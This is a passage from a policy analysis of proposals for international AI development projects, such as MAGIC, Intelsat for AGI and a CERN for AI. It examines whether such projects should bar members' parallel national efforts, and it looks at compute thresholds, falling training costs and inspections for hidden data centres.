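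The leading countries might simply refuse to sign. Hausenloy and colleagues set political feasibility aside, but they suggest that the United States and a few other countries could begin with national bans and build a treaty on them. This doesn't explain why the United States would start a ban. They also point to the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but chemical companies could sell substitutes for those chemicals. The substitute for today's frontier AI would be a safer design, and they acknowledge that they have little evidence for one yet.

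They also accept that a single laboratory could be slow and shut out good ideas. As one remedy, they consider a network of fewer than ten co-ordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. Several members might then keep something like a national laboratory under shared rules, but the network would be harder to secure than a single laboratory.

A fixed limit also weakens as training methods improve. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train would take an eighth of that three years later, well below the limit. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the limit over time, which would keep the ban effective but also extend it to projects that many more countries could afford.

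### A monopoly for a small coalition

Writing for Forethought in January 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill set out a more detailed plan called Intelsat for AGI. He thinks most of the gains would come from stopping the leading country from becoming a dictatorship and from giving the project "a de facto or de jure monopoly on the development of AGI". A monopoly is de facto if nobody else can keep up, and de jure if the law forbids others to try. The plan aims for some of each by combining limits on training outside the project with training runs inside it that are perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen.

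The project would have nine founding members. Five are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which would be included because they help make advanced chips. France and Italy could join only later, by buying equity. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, despite its chip factories, to make it easier for China to join.

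The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the eight other founders would together hold 15%. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, and later members and companies could buy the remaining 23%. Votes would be proportional to equity, except that companies would have no votes. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or amending the treaty, would need two-thirds of the votes.

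In the main proposal, major decisions would also need the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, but the draft treaty in the appendix omits this condition. If companies bought the whole 23%, no more than 77% of the equity would carry votes, and the American share of the votes would be at least 52 ÷ 77, or 67.5%. The United States could then make major decisions alone as well under the draft treaty, but would need the support of five of the other eight founders under the main proposal.

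The summary and the draft treaty also differ on parallel development. In the summary, members agree to "ban all frontier training runs outside of the project". The draft treaty sets up a licensing system, under which members could train a model above 10²⁷ FLOP if the organisation approved and they accepted oversight to verify that the model could not automate much of AI research. The treaty does not list these approvals among the major decisions, so the United States could apparently license its own companies and refuse Germany's.

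Countries outside the organisation would face much the same limit. Those that observed it and did not attack members would be considered in good standing. They would receive a share of the profits, access to some models and a promise that nobody would use the project's AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would cut off AI-related trade with countries not in good standing.

MacAskill lists concentration of power as one of the main worries about such a project, and some of the safeguards against it are physical. Half of the computing capacity would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. If the technology allowed, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, and two-thirds of them would have to agree before anyone could use it. These measures would make it harder for the United States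 to seize the project, but they would not protect the rest of the world if the founders agreed to dominate it.

The United States might also refuse to join, since it could probably build AGI without most of these partners. Forethought suggests attracting it with shared costs, foreign talent and a secure supply of chips, but also suggests that its allies could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment or start a rival project, an "Airbus for AGI". Once in force, the treaty would restrict training outside the shared project, so the allies would lose much of their ability to fall back on a rival one. They would still have their part of the chip supply chain and the switches.

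The agreement would be temporary, as Intelsat's first agreements were. Members would have to replace it within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. By then, an organisation with an American majority might be the only one with AGI, and its smaller members would have little to bargain with.

### Forbidding only the most dangerous training

Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* proposes a much narrower clause. It would reserve a training run for the shared project only if the run exceeded a FLOP threshold and aimed at certain dangerous abilities. The main one is automating AI research or chip design, because each improvement could then speed up the next until progress became too fast for governments to manage. The clause would also cover AI that could help create other catastrophic technologies, such as engineered pathogens.

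A member could still train a very large model for economic forecasting, scientific education or policy advice. Forethought wants governments to encourage such work with grants, prizes and promises to buy the results, because it could help them cope with rapid change. Members could therefore keep many of the projects worth having as supplements, but they would lose their hedge against being denied AI that can do AI research, the shared project's most powerful product.

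The clause could require companies to get permission for every run above the threshold, or it could simply forbid them to produce a model with the dangerous abilities. Requiring permission is more restrictive but less risky. Few companies could afford such large runs, so the project could audit each model several times during training or place its own supervisors inside the company. A company that broke the rule could lose the right to train models, and its staff could go to prison. Companies would also have less reason to break the rule than under a full ban, because they could still sell other kinds of profitable models.

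It is hard to define which models a ban should cover. A model that is good at programming is also useful for AI research, and most governments will want models that are good at programming. Forethought compares the ban to laws against financial fraud, which courts enforce even though no law can describe every fraud precisely. The comparison is convincing for companies, which answer to courts, but less so for states, because a government accused of breaking an unclear rule could dispute the charge for years while its project continued.

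Someone might also train a permitted model a little further until it gained a forbidden ability. Forethought concedes that this could be too difficult to prevent, but thinks the benefits of helpful AI may justify a small increase in risk.

### Letting the shared project outgrow the others

Belfield (2024) proposes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* to leave existing projects alone at first. The United States, its allies and leading companies would order the next generation of chips in advance, build one large data centre and train a model as a pilot. If the pilot succeeded, they would decide every year or two whether to pay for a larger one. They would bring in the remaining company and national projects only in the fourth of five phases.

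Belfield proposes that chipmakers sell their newest chips first to the partnership, and perhaps to nobody else for a set period, without "banning" private developers. Other developers could buy those chips once the partnership had moved on to the next generation, and could meanwhile build smaller models or adapt the partnership's. A national project would remain legal, but it would usually be a generation of chips behind. Like the American launch conditions for Symphonie, this would work only while a few suppliers controlled the best chips and were willing to co-operate.

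Belfield admits that going from perhaps four leading projects to one would concentrate power and could reduce experimentation. Belfield replies that rising costs are already concentrating frontier AI in very few companies, and that legislatures and courts could supervise a public partnership. In Belfield's ranking, the allied partnership places above both a private and a national project on five of seven criteria, including safety and legitimacy, but last on feasibility.

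The allies would have less formal power than in Intelsat for AGI. Belfield expects the United States to make the final decisions and only notify or consult the others, who could object or leave. To make the threat of leaving more credible, Belfield describes a rival project that would combine Dutch and East Asian chip technology, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. This would be a doubtful second-best option, partly because the East Asian allies depend on American protection against China. It would be even harder to build if the allies had merged their national projects into the partnership, and the partnership would be growing more powerful at the same time.

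Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, describes a similar merger in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. A growing group of countries and companies would first work together on secure chips and data centres, then on safety, and only then combine their efforts to train far more capable models. To deal with outsiders, Brundage would rely on the shared project being so far ahead that a small project could not catch up even by ignoring safety.

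Brundage notes that a member with its own secret project could use its votes to slow the shared one while it caught up. One remedy would be to leave some decisions to randomly chosen people with no stake in a rival project. Another would be to divide the technical secrets among teams, so that no defector could take them all. This would limit what a member could gain from a secret project, but it would not stop the member from running one.

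On concentration of power, Brundage argues that many people can share control over AI even if one organisation builds it, much as governments regulate electricity monopolies. The comparison works only if governments remain more powerful than the organisation, and they may not if it builds AI far more capable than people.

### Pools for countries that are behind

In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose a partnership of countries outside the United States and China, partly to protect their sovereignty. They do not ask members to give up national projects, but they describe national champions as fragmented, expensive and behind the frontier. They project that the computers needed to train a leading model will cost about $21 billion in 2028, up from $3 billion in 2025. Under their proposal, companies in member countries could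 concentrate on adapting the shared models to particular uses.

This applies the absorption view of ESA to AI, with cost rather than a ban deterring parallel national projects. But the partnership that Abecassis and colleagues propose could link computing centres that remained under national control, alongside a few main sites. They argue that the investment would leave members with skilled people, data and infrastructure even if the partnership never reached the frontier. A member could put these to national use if the partnership failed.

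In *CERN for AI*, Juijn, Pataki and colleagues make a similar case for a European institution that would try to develop trustworthy general-purpose AI, at an estimated cost of €30–35 billion over three years. They object that governments spread the money for existing European efforts too thinly. In one case, 16 EU countries were sharing less than €100 million to train models in their own languages.

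The follow-up paper, *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), proposes letting the institution suspend or expel a member for passing on technology without permission or for deliberately obstructing its mission. Building a national model without using the institution's secrets would probably not count as either. Full members would vote and have access to the more sensitive work, while partial members would pay less and have less access. A government with doubts could therefore start as a partial member and keep its own project.

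States would give up little freedom by joining these pools, so refusal to join is a smaller problem than for the stricter plans. The main objection, from people who want restraint, is that another frontier laboratory would do nothing directly to slow the American and Chinese ones and might make the race worse. Abecassis and colleagues argue that the partnership would give its members more influence over international rules, and that its responsible methods would attract researchers and press other developers to improve. Countries with frontier models would probably have more say in the rules, but they would also have more to lose from strict ones.

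### Inspectors instead of a joint laboratory

Another approach is to let national projects continue and inspect them. Its advocates' model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states with civil nuclear programmes do not divert material to weapons. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have both called for a similar body for AI. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

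Belfield gives a detailed version, separate from the plan for an allied partnership. Governments would require companies to report large training runs in advance and assess the risks, and might eventually have to approve each run. An international agency would check that governments were enforcing these rules. Auditors could send unexpected mathematical problems to randomly chosen chips in a data centre, and a late answer might mean that the chip was busy with an undeclared training run. Countries could not import the most advanced chips unless the agency had certified their rules.

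A member could keep a frontier project of any size if it followed the rules, so it would not lose its fallback or have to trust a single laboratory. Governments would then have fewer reasons to refuse. Enforcement also looks feasible while the industry stays concentrated. Belfield expects regulators to deal with only five to ten companies, and many steps in making AI chips have one to three suppliers. By comparison, the sensitive goods on the international nuclear control lists have at least six manufacturers each.

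Hausenloy and colleagues object that inspections of finished models come too late. Belfield's scheme partly answers this, because regulators would act before and during training. But if each project only has to meet a safety standard, many countries can still race to build more powerful AI within the rules. Some advocates of inspection therefore want governments to agree on red lines first, meaning abilities or kinds of training that no project may pursue. Red lines would be stricter than an exclusivity clause in one respect, since they would also bind any shared laboratory.

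### The plans compared

| Plan | Aim | Scope of the ban | Enforcement | Existing national projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC, Hausenloy and colleagues | Restraint and safer designs | All other training above 10²⁴ FLOP, worldwide | Cloud companies, mutual checks, export controls | Stop if above the limit |
| Intelsat for AGI, Forethought | Build AGI first and be able to pause | Training above 10²⁷ FLOP without a licence | Oversight of training, loss of AI trade | Continue under licence |
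| Narrow clause, Forethought | Delay dangerous abilities, speed up helpful ones | Large runs aimed at automating AI research or similar dangers | Audits, supervisors, criminal penalties | Continue, apart from the reserved work |
| Allied partnership, Belfield | Safe development with a lead over rivals | None | Priority for the newest chips | Merge late or fall behind |
| Gradual merger, Brundage | Safe civilian AI for everyone | None | The project's own lead | Merge gradually or fall behind |
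| Multinational partnership, Abecassis and colleagues | Sovereignty and capability | None | None needed | Continue |
| CERN for AI, Petropoulos and colleagues | Trustworthy European AI | None | Expulsion for leaks or obstruction | Continue |
| Inspection agency, Belfield | Safe national projects | Runs that break safety rules | Audits, inspections, limits on chip imports | Continue if they comply |

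The same exclusivity clause would disadvantage some members much more than others. Intelsat for AGI would hire one or more existing companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and put half of its computing capacity in the United States. If the organisation broke up, the United States would still have the companies, most of the engineers and half of the machines. Germany or Japan would have given up the chance to develop comparable companies of their own. Unless the plan also moved skills and equipment to the other members, they would have a much worse fallback than the United States. MAGIC suggests a neutral site such as Singapore, which would at least avoid leaving the machines with a great power.

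### European schemes now under way

No current European scheme appears to stop its members from developing frontier AI nationally, and EU law partly explains why. Article 4(3) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the EU run programmes in research, technology and space, but these must not prevent member states from running their own. The rule would also cover the CERN for AI if it became a Joint Undertaking, the type of EU research body that Petropoulos and colleagues recommend. The EU could restrict dangerous training by using its powers to regulate the single market, as it did for the AI Act. Such a law would apply to developers across the EU, whether or not their governments belonged to the shared project.

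The European Commission's Frontier AI Initiative aims to bring European companies and researchers together to develop advanced models. It mainly offers support, such as time on public supercomputers, and companies can decline it and carry on alone.

According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, European countries have also agreed to set up a joint laboratory, the European Future AI Lab, with private partners to reduce their reliance on American and Chinese providers. It should open in the second quarter of 2027 with a little over €1 billion. That is about a thirtieth of what Juijn and colleagues thought a competitive institution would need, so the laboratory is unlikely to make national projects redundant.

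Another scheme, RAISE, will support the use of AI in science. The Centre for Future Generations, the think tank behind both papers on a CERN for AI, thinks RAISE could become the research hub of a CERN for AI if the EU designs it well. However, *The European Commission is playing with words*, a viewpoint in Science|Business, argues that the Commission's initiatives fall far short of CERN, which gathers people, money and equipment in one place.

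The AI gigafactories may make parallel national development easier. These are very large data centres that the EU, national governments and companies plan to fund together. In 2025 Abecassis and colleagues expected five by 2027, each with more than 100,000 advanced chips. According to the news agency Xinhua, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen spoke in November 2026 of seven, costing about €30 billion.

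If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and training uses 40% of that, a gigafactory with 100,000 chips would pass MAGIC's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours and Intelsat for AGI's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 290 days. Newer chips would be faster. Many users will share each gigafactory, so a host government could not easily take one over for a single training run. But if European governments later joined a project with a strict exclusivity clause, they would have to agree to leave some of this capacity unused or open it to inspectors.

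## When parallel national development would defeat restraint

Whether members need to leave that capacity idle depends on what the project's founders want to restrain. They might want to limit the highest capability anyone reaches, reduce the number of competitors racing one another, or keep dangerous capability from spreading. Many people who favour restraint want all three, but parallel development undermines some of these goals much more than others.

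### Three aims of restraint

A limit on the highest AI capability in the world fails if even one project exceeds it. A national project that stays below the limit does not defeat it, however large the project is. The shared project could also exceed the limit, so the limit has to bind the shared project as well as its members.

The more national projects continue alongside a joint one, the less the joint project reduces the number of racers. If three states with separate frontier projects merge them, the number falls from three to one. If they set up a joint project and all keep their own, it rises to four.

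A project that is far behind adds less pressure, though. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. The risk of disaster depends on how far the leading firm has gone beyond what safety research can handle. In the equilibrium they call pacing, the lagging firm goes as fast as it can, while the leader stops at a chosen distance and waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. A lagging national project can therefore coexist with restraint at the frontier until it draws level. After that, both firms keep racing if the risk of disaster is low, pacing is the only outcome if it is high, and either can happen in between.

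The risk that a dangerous model will spread depends on how many places hold it or the knowledge needed to build it. If each project had a 5% chance a year of having its model stolen, and the thefts were independent, the chance of at least one theft among four projects would be about 19% a year. A ban on national projects would reduce this risk, but so would better security. A badly guarded shared project with staff from many countries could leak more than a single well-guarded national laboratory.

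A policy can serve one of these aims and fail at another. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, consider a single national project run by the American government. They rate the risk of misuse as low, because few others would get the technology, but the risk of losing control of the AI as high, because the project would be racing other countries.

### How long a shortage of money holds members back

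In an illustrative example with invented budgets, three states each have 10 units to spend on AI. Each pays 6 into a pool and keeps 4. A frontier model costs 12, so the pool of 18 can fund one, but no member can fund one alone. That limit is realistic for most countries, since Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone. A ban on national projects therefore looks unnecessary at first.

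But the cost of any given capability keeps falling as researchers find better training methods. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. They then estimated how much less computation later models needed to reach the same point on it. Their central estimate is a sixfold fall each year. If costs fall at that rate, the wait until a member can afford today's frontier model is

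delay in years = ln(cost ÷ retained budget) ÷ ln(yearly fall in cost)

For a member with 4 units, the wait is ln 3 ÷ ln 6, or about 0.61 years (seven months). Without the pool, each state would have had 10 units and waited about five weeks. Pooling the money has therefore lengthened the wait by roughly six months.

| Budget each member keeps | Cost falls 3× a year | 6× a year | 9× a year | 50× a year |
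|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 units | 8 months | 5 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| 4 units | 12 months | 7 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| 2 units | 20 months | 12 months | 10 months | 5 months |
| 1 unit | 27 months | 17 months | 14 months | 8 months |

The rate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' estimates range from no fall, in which case a member never catches up, to a fiftyfold fall. A second method gave a central estimate of ninefold. The threefold column matches the historical trend cited in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

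Taking more of the members' money adds little delay. At the sixfold rate, halving what a member keeps adds less than five months. To hold members back for five years, the pool would have to leave each of them with about 0.0015 units, roughly a 6,500th of the original budget, which would effectively ban parallel national development.

If the pool spends all 18 units and keeps advancing, a member with 4 units can catch up with today's model but will stay about ten months behind the pool's latest. That might satisfy a project whose purpose is to lead, but a project for restraint is supposed to slow down or stop at some point, and the longer it does, the further a member can overtake it. If the pool builds the 12-unit model and then pauses for two years, a member's 4 units would by the end of the pause buy what 144 units bought at the start, which is twelve times what the pool's model cost.

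I think this is the strongest argument for an exclusivity clause.

 Plans that rely on the shared project's lead to deter rivals, such as Belfield's and Brundage's, work only while the project keeps advancing.

### Know-how that members take home

The example assumes that a member benefits from every improvement in training methods, but companies keep many of these secret. If a member knew only the published methods, its costs might fall threefold a year, and it would wait twelve months instead of seven for today's frontier model. Joining the pool could remove that extra delay, because the member's own researchers would work there and learn its methods.

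A single leak can matter more than the yearly trend. If returning staff bring home a technique that halves the computation needed to build the model, a member with 4 units waits less than three months. If it cuts the computation to a third, the member can build the model at once. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. Innovations of that size are rare, but a pool that gathers the best researchers is a likely place for the next one.

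Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well as large training runs. In the example, if a research ban slowed the fall in costs from sixfold to 1.5-fold a year, the delay would grow from seven months to more than two and a half years, a far larger gain than halving the members' budgets would give. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that an agreement might also have to prohibit research that would undermine inspections, such as methods for training one model across many scattered sites.

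This would require a much more intrusive agreement. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Still, a state that accepts limits on its data centres might well refuse to let foreign officials question its scientists.

### Whether membership removes the motive

Supporters of a joint project can reply that members with guaranteed access to its AI would have no reason to build their own. The earlier hedge test, p × L > c, helps check this. Guaranteed access lowers *p*, the chance that the pool fails the member, but not *L*, the loss the member would suffer if it did.

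Suppose a national project costs €20 billion and guaranteed access cuts *p* from 30% to 5%. If a member would lose €200 billion by having no AI of its own, the expected loss falls from €60 billion to €10 billion, which is less than the project costs, so the member should give it up. If the AI is militarily decisive and the loss would be €1 trillion, the expected loss is still €50 billion, and the member should keep its project.

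Falling costs weaken the reply further. A year later, at the sixfold rate, the same project would cost about €3.3 billion, so even the first member would have reason to build it. That member's potential loss might also shrink if the pool moved on and the older model became less valuable, but this is less likely during a pause.

A guarantee of access also protects a member against only some of the ways a pool can fail it. Members might disagree about what the shared system should do. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), a theoretical paper on jointly owned AI, warns that nations in this position may prefer to build separate systems. A member might also fear that another member is secretly building a more powerful system, and access to the pool's weaker model would not do much to reassure it.

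If members can verify a ban, that last fear may give them less reason to break it. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as a trust dilemma, in which a state would prefer not to build something so dangerous if it were confident that its rival would not. On this view, states race mainly because they fear each other, so inspections could remove much of the reason to keep a national programme as a hedge.

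Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find that this holds only under some conditions. They model two states that each choose to race or pause, and assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the states consider a catastrophe bad enough compared with losing the race, both pause. If they consider it somewhat less bad, each will pause only if it trusts the other to. If they consider it less bad still, either both race or the weaker state races while the stronger one pauses.

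A mutual pause is easier to sustain when the winner of a race would gain less, so a pool that shares its benefits widely should help. But states are most tempted to race when they are almost level, so a pool that shares its know-how could increase the temptation by bringing its members closer in capability.

Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, comes closer to modelling a joint project. In the model, racing laboratories share computing power and data, which makes each of their projects more valuable. If two projects are worth 100 each and sharing raises their combined value by 20%, each rises to 120. The laboratories then reach release sooner, with less time for safety research. Kapelko finds that sharing increases expected harm unless the laboratories pay a fee that reflects the acceleration and funds safety work. The fee prevents this increase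 only if the safety work does little to advance capabilities.

None of these models includes a pool whose members also keep national projects. They support the direction of the effects described here but give no good estimate of their size.

There is also a serious argument for letting members keep some national capacity. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests judging an agreement by how much the first state to break it would gain. If every member keeps its chips under inspection, a member that breaks the agreement can restart quickly, but so can the others, so its head start may be small. This resembles the inexpensive form of nuclear hedging. An exclusivity clause could therefore forbid frontier training while letting members keep data centres and engineers.

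### Measures short of a ban

The mildest alternative is notification. A 2023 American executive order required companies to tell the government about plans to train models above 10²⁶ FLOP, until its repeal in January 2025 (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). Intelsat's record suggests that notice alone would not stop a determined member, but it could still make a race less intense. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

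The trigger for notification needs care. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends reports whenever a project's *effective compute* grows by a set factor. This measure counts better methods as well as more computation. If the trigger is fourfold growth and efficiency improves sixfold a year, a member would have to report after about nine months even if it bought no more chips.

A fixed threshold in FLOP has no such correction. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), reports that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Some of them advanced the frontier. The Intelsat for AGI plan would require a licence only above 10²⁷ FLOP, so a member could have trained most of these models without one.

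According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic has recommended since June that regulators lower their threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP. The lower threshold would cover more models for a time. At the sixfold rate, though, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 10²⁵ in about 15 months and 10²⁴ in about two and a half years. Members would therefore have to keep lowering the limit, as MAGIC would.

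backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls Kaplan's figures very bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring computation. A reply there points out that Kaplan described most of the models, so the largest may have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A threshold may therefore still catch the very best models when they first appear, but it will not catch cheaper copies of their abilities for long.

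Governments could limit pretraining loss instead of computation. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on it. Such a limit would account for improvements in training methods. But Kaplan notes that pretraining loss does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve problems and write code. A member could use reinforcement learning to make its model considerably more capable while staying within the limit.

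Pooling chips as well as money would be a stronger restraint, because a member with money but no chips cannot train a large model. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the American government might create a de facto ban by directing the necessary computing power to its own project, although its legal authority to do so is contested. An international pool would need its members to hand over chips they already own, or at least give it first claim on new ones. As in the money example, the restraint weakens with time. Leaving members with a tenth of the chips they would otherwise have delays them by only about 15 months at the sixfold rate.

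A gentler version would limit how members use their chips. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose auditing how much of its computing power a company uses to make AI more capable. In their example, pacing cuts that share from 66% to 20%, and most of the rest serves customers or supports other work. If a member in the worked example could use only 20% of its 4 units for capabilities, it would wait about 18 months for the frontier model.

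It is hard to decide which work counts as capabilities development. Westover and Sheffield accept in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (2026) that no definition can draw the boundary exactly. They would rather include some harmless work than let companies relabel dangerous work as safety research. A government running a national project would have the same incentive to relabel, and auditors would find a government harder to overrule than a company.

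### What inspectors can find

Inspection works best on projects that members declare. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that inspectors with access to a known data centre could monitor its chips, rerun samples of its work and, as a last resort, cut the power. A permitted national project would therefore be fairly manageable. A ban would simplify the inspectors' job in one respect, because they would only have to establish that large-scale training was taking place, not whether a particular run was safe.

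Hidden data centres are much harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten measure the size of data centres in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that is usually visible in satellite images. A site with 1,000 has cooling equipment like a hospital's or hotel's, and 100 fit inside a shipping container. One automated system for finding data centres in satellite images detected every site above 10 megawatts in its test and missed every smaller one. Deliberate concealment makes detection harder still, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s.

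On the assumptions used earlier for a gigafactory, 10,000 H100s can complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 290 days. A site with that many chips is roughly the smallest that satellites reliably find, and the run is larger than the ones used to train most of the 2026 Claude models. At the sixfold rate, 1,000 chips could produce the same capability in the same time about 15 months later, and inspectors would then have to find one unremarkable building among thousands.

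Scher and colleagues respond with a far stricter rule, which would require any group of more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored facility. They also want governments to find existing chips before secret state projects become common. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that, after a thorough search of ownership records, perhaps a million of the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips would remain unaccounted for, enough for a hundred hidden sites of 10,000 chips each. Many of those chips probably belong to small companies with nothing to hide, but inspectors could not assume so.

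A secret laboratory would be as hard to detect under a ban on parallel development as under an inspection scheme. The ban's main advantage is that members would have fewer legally held chips, trained staff and excuses to start one with.

### Companies and countries outside the rule

A clause that applied only to members' state projects would miss most frontier development, because private companies do it. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, a data analysis from the research group Epoch AI, that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, Anthropic spends as much as the European Future AI Lab's initial funding in about two weeks. A government could also obey such a clause on paper by closing its own laboratory and hiring a national company to continue the work.

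Members would therefore have to restrict the companies in their territory as well. Some companies have asked for slower development. Fudenberg and Koh note that the heads of several leading American AI companies supported pacing frontier AI development in September 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well they oversee it and how they divide their computing power. Voluntary disclosure would help governments write a rule, but a company under pressure from a rival could stop disclosing at any time.

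Countries outside the agreement limit what even a perfect clause can achieve. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They expect the next competitor to catch up in perhaps a couple of years if the United States and China stopped together without enforcing the halt elsewhere. A pool of middle powers could ban all its members' national projects with almost no effect on how capable the world's most advanced AI is.

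Scher and colleagues would press non-members with chip export controls, then sanctions, and in extreme cases disruption of their projects. Forethought's narrower ban offers outsiders a more attractive reason to stay out of the race, because they would get access to many advanced but less dangerous AI systems and so have less need to build their own industry. This should work better on countries that mainly want economic benefits than on those that want military power, for which the forbidden capabilities may be the main attraction.
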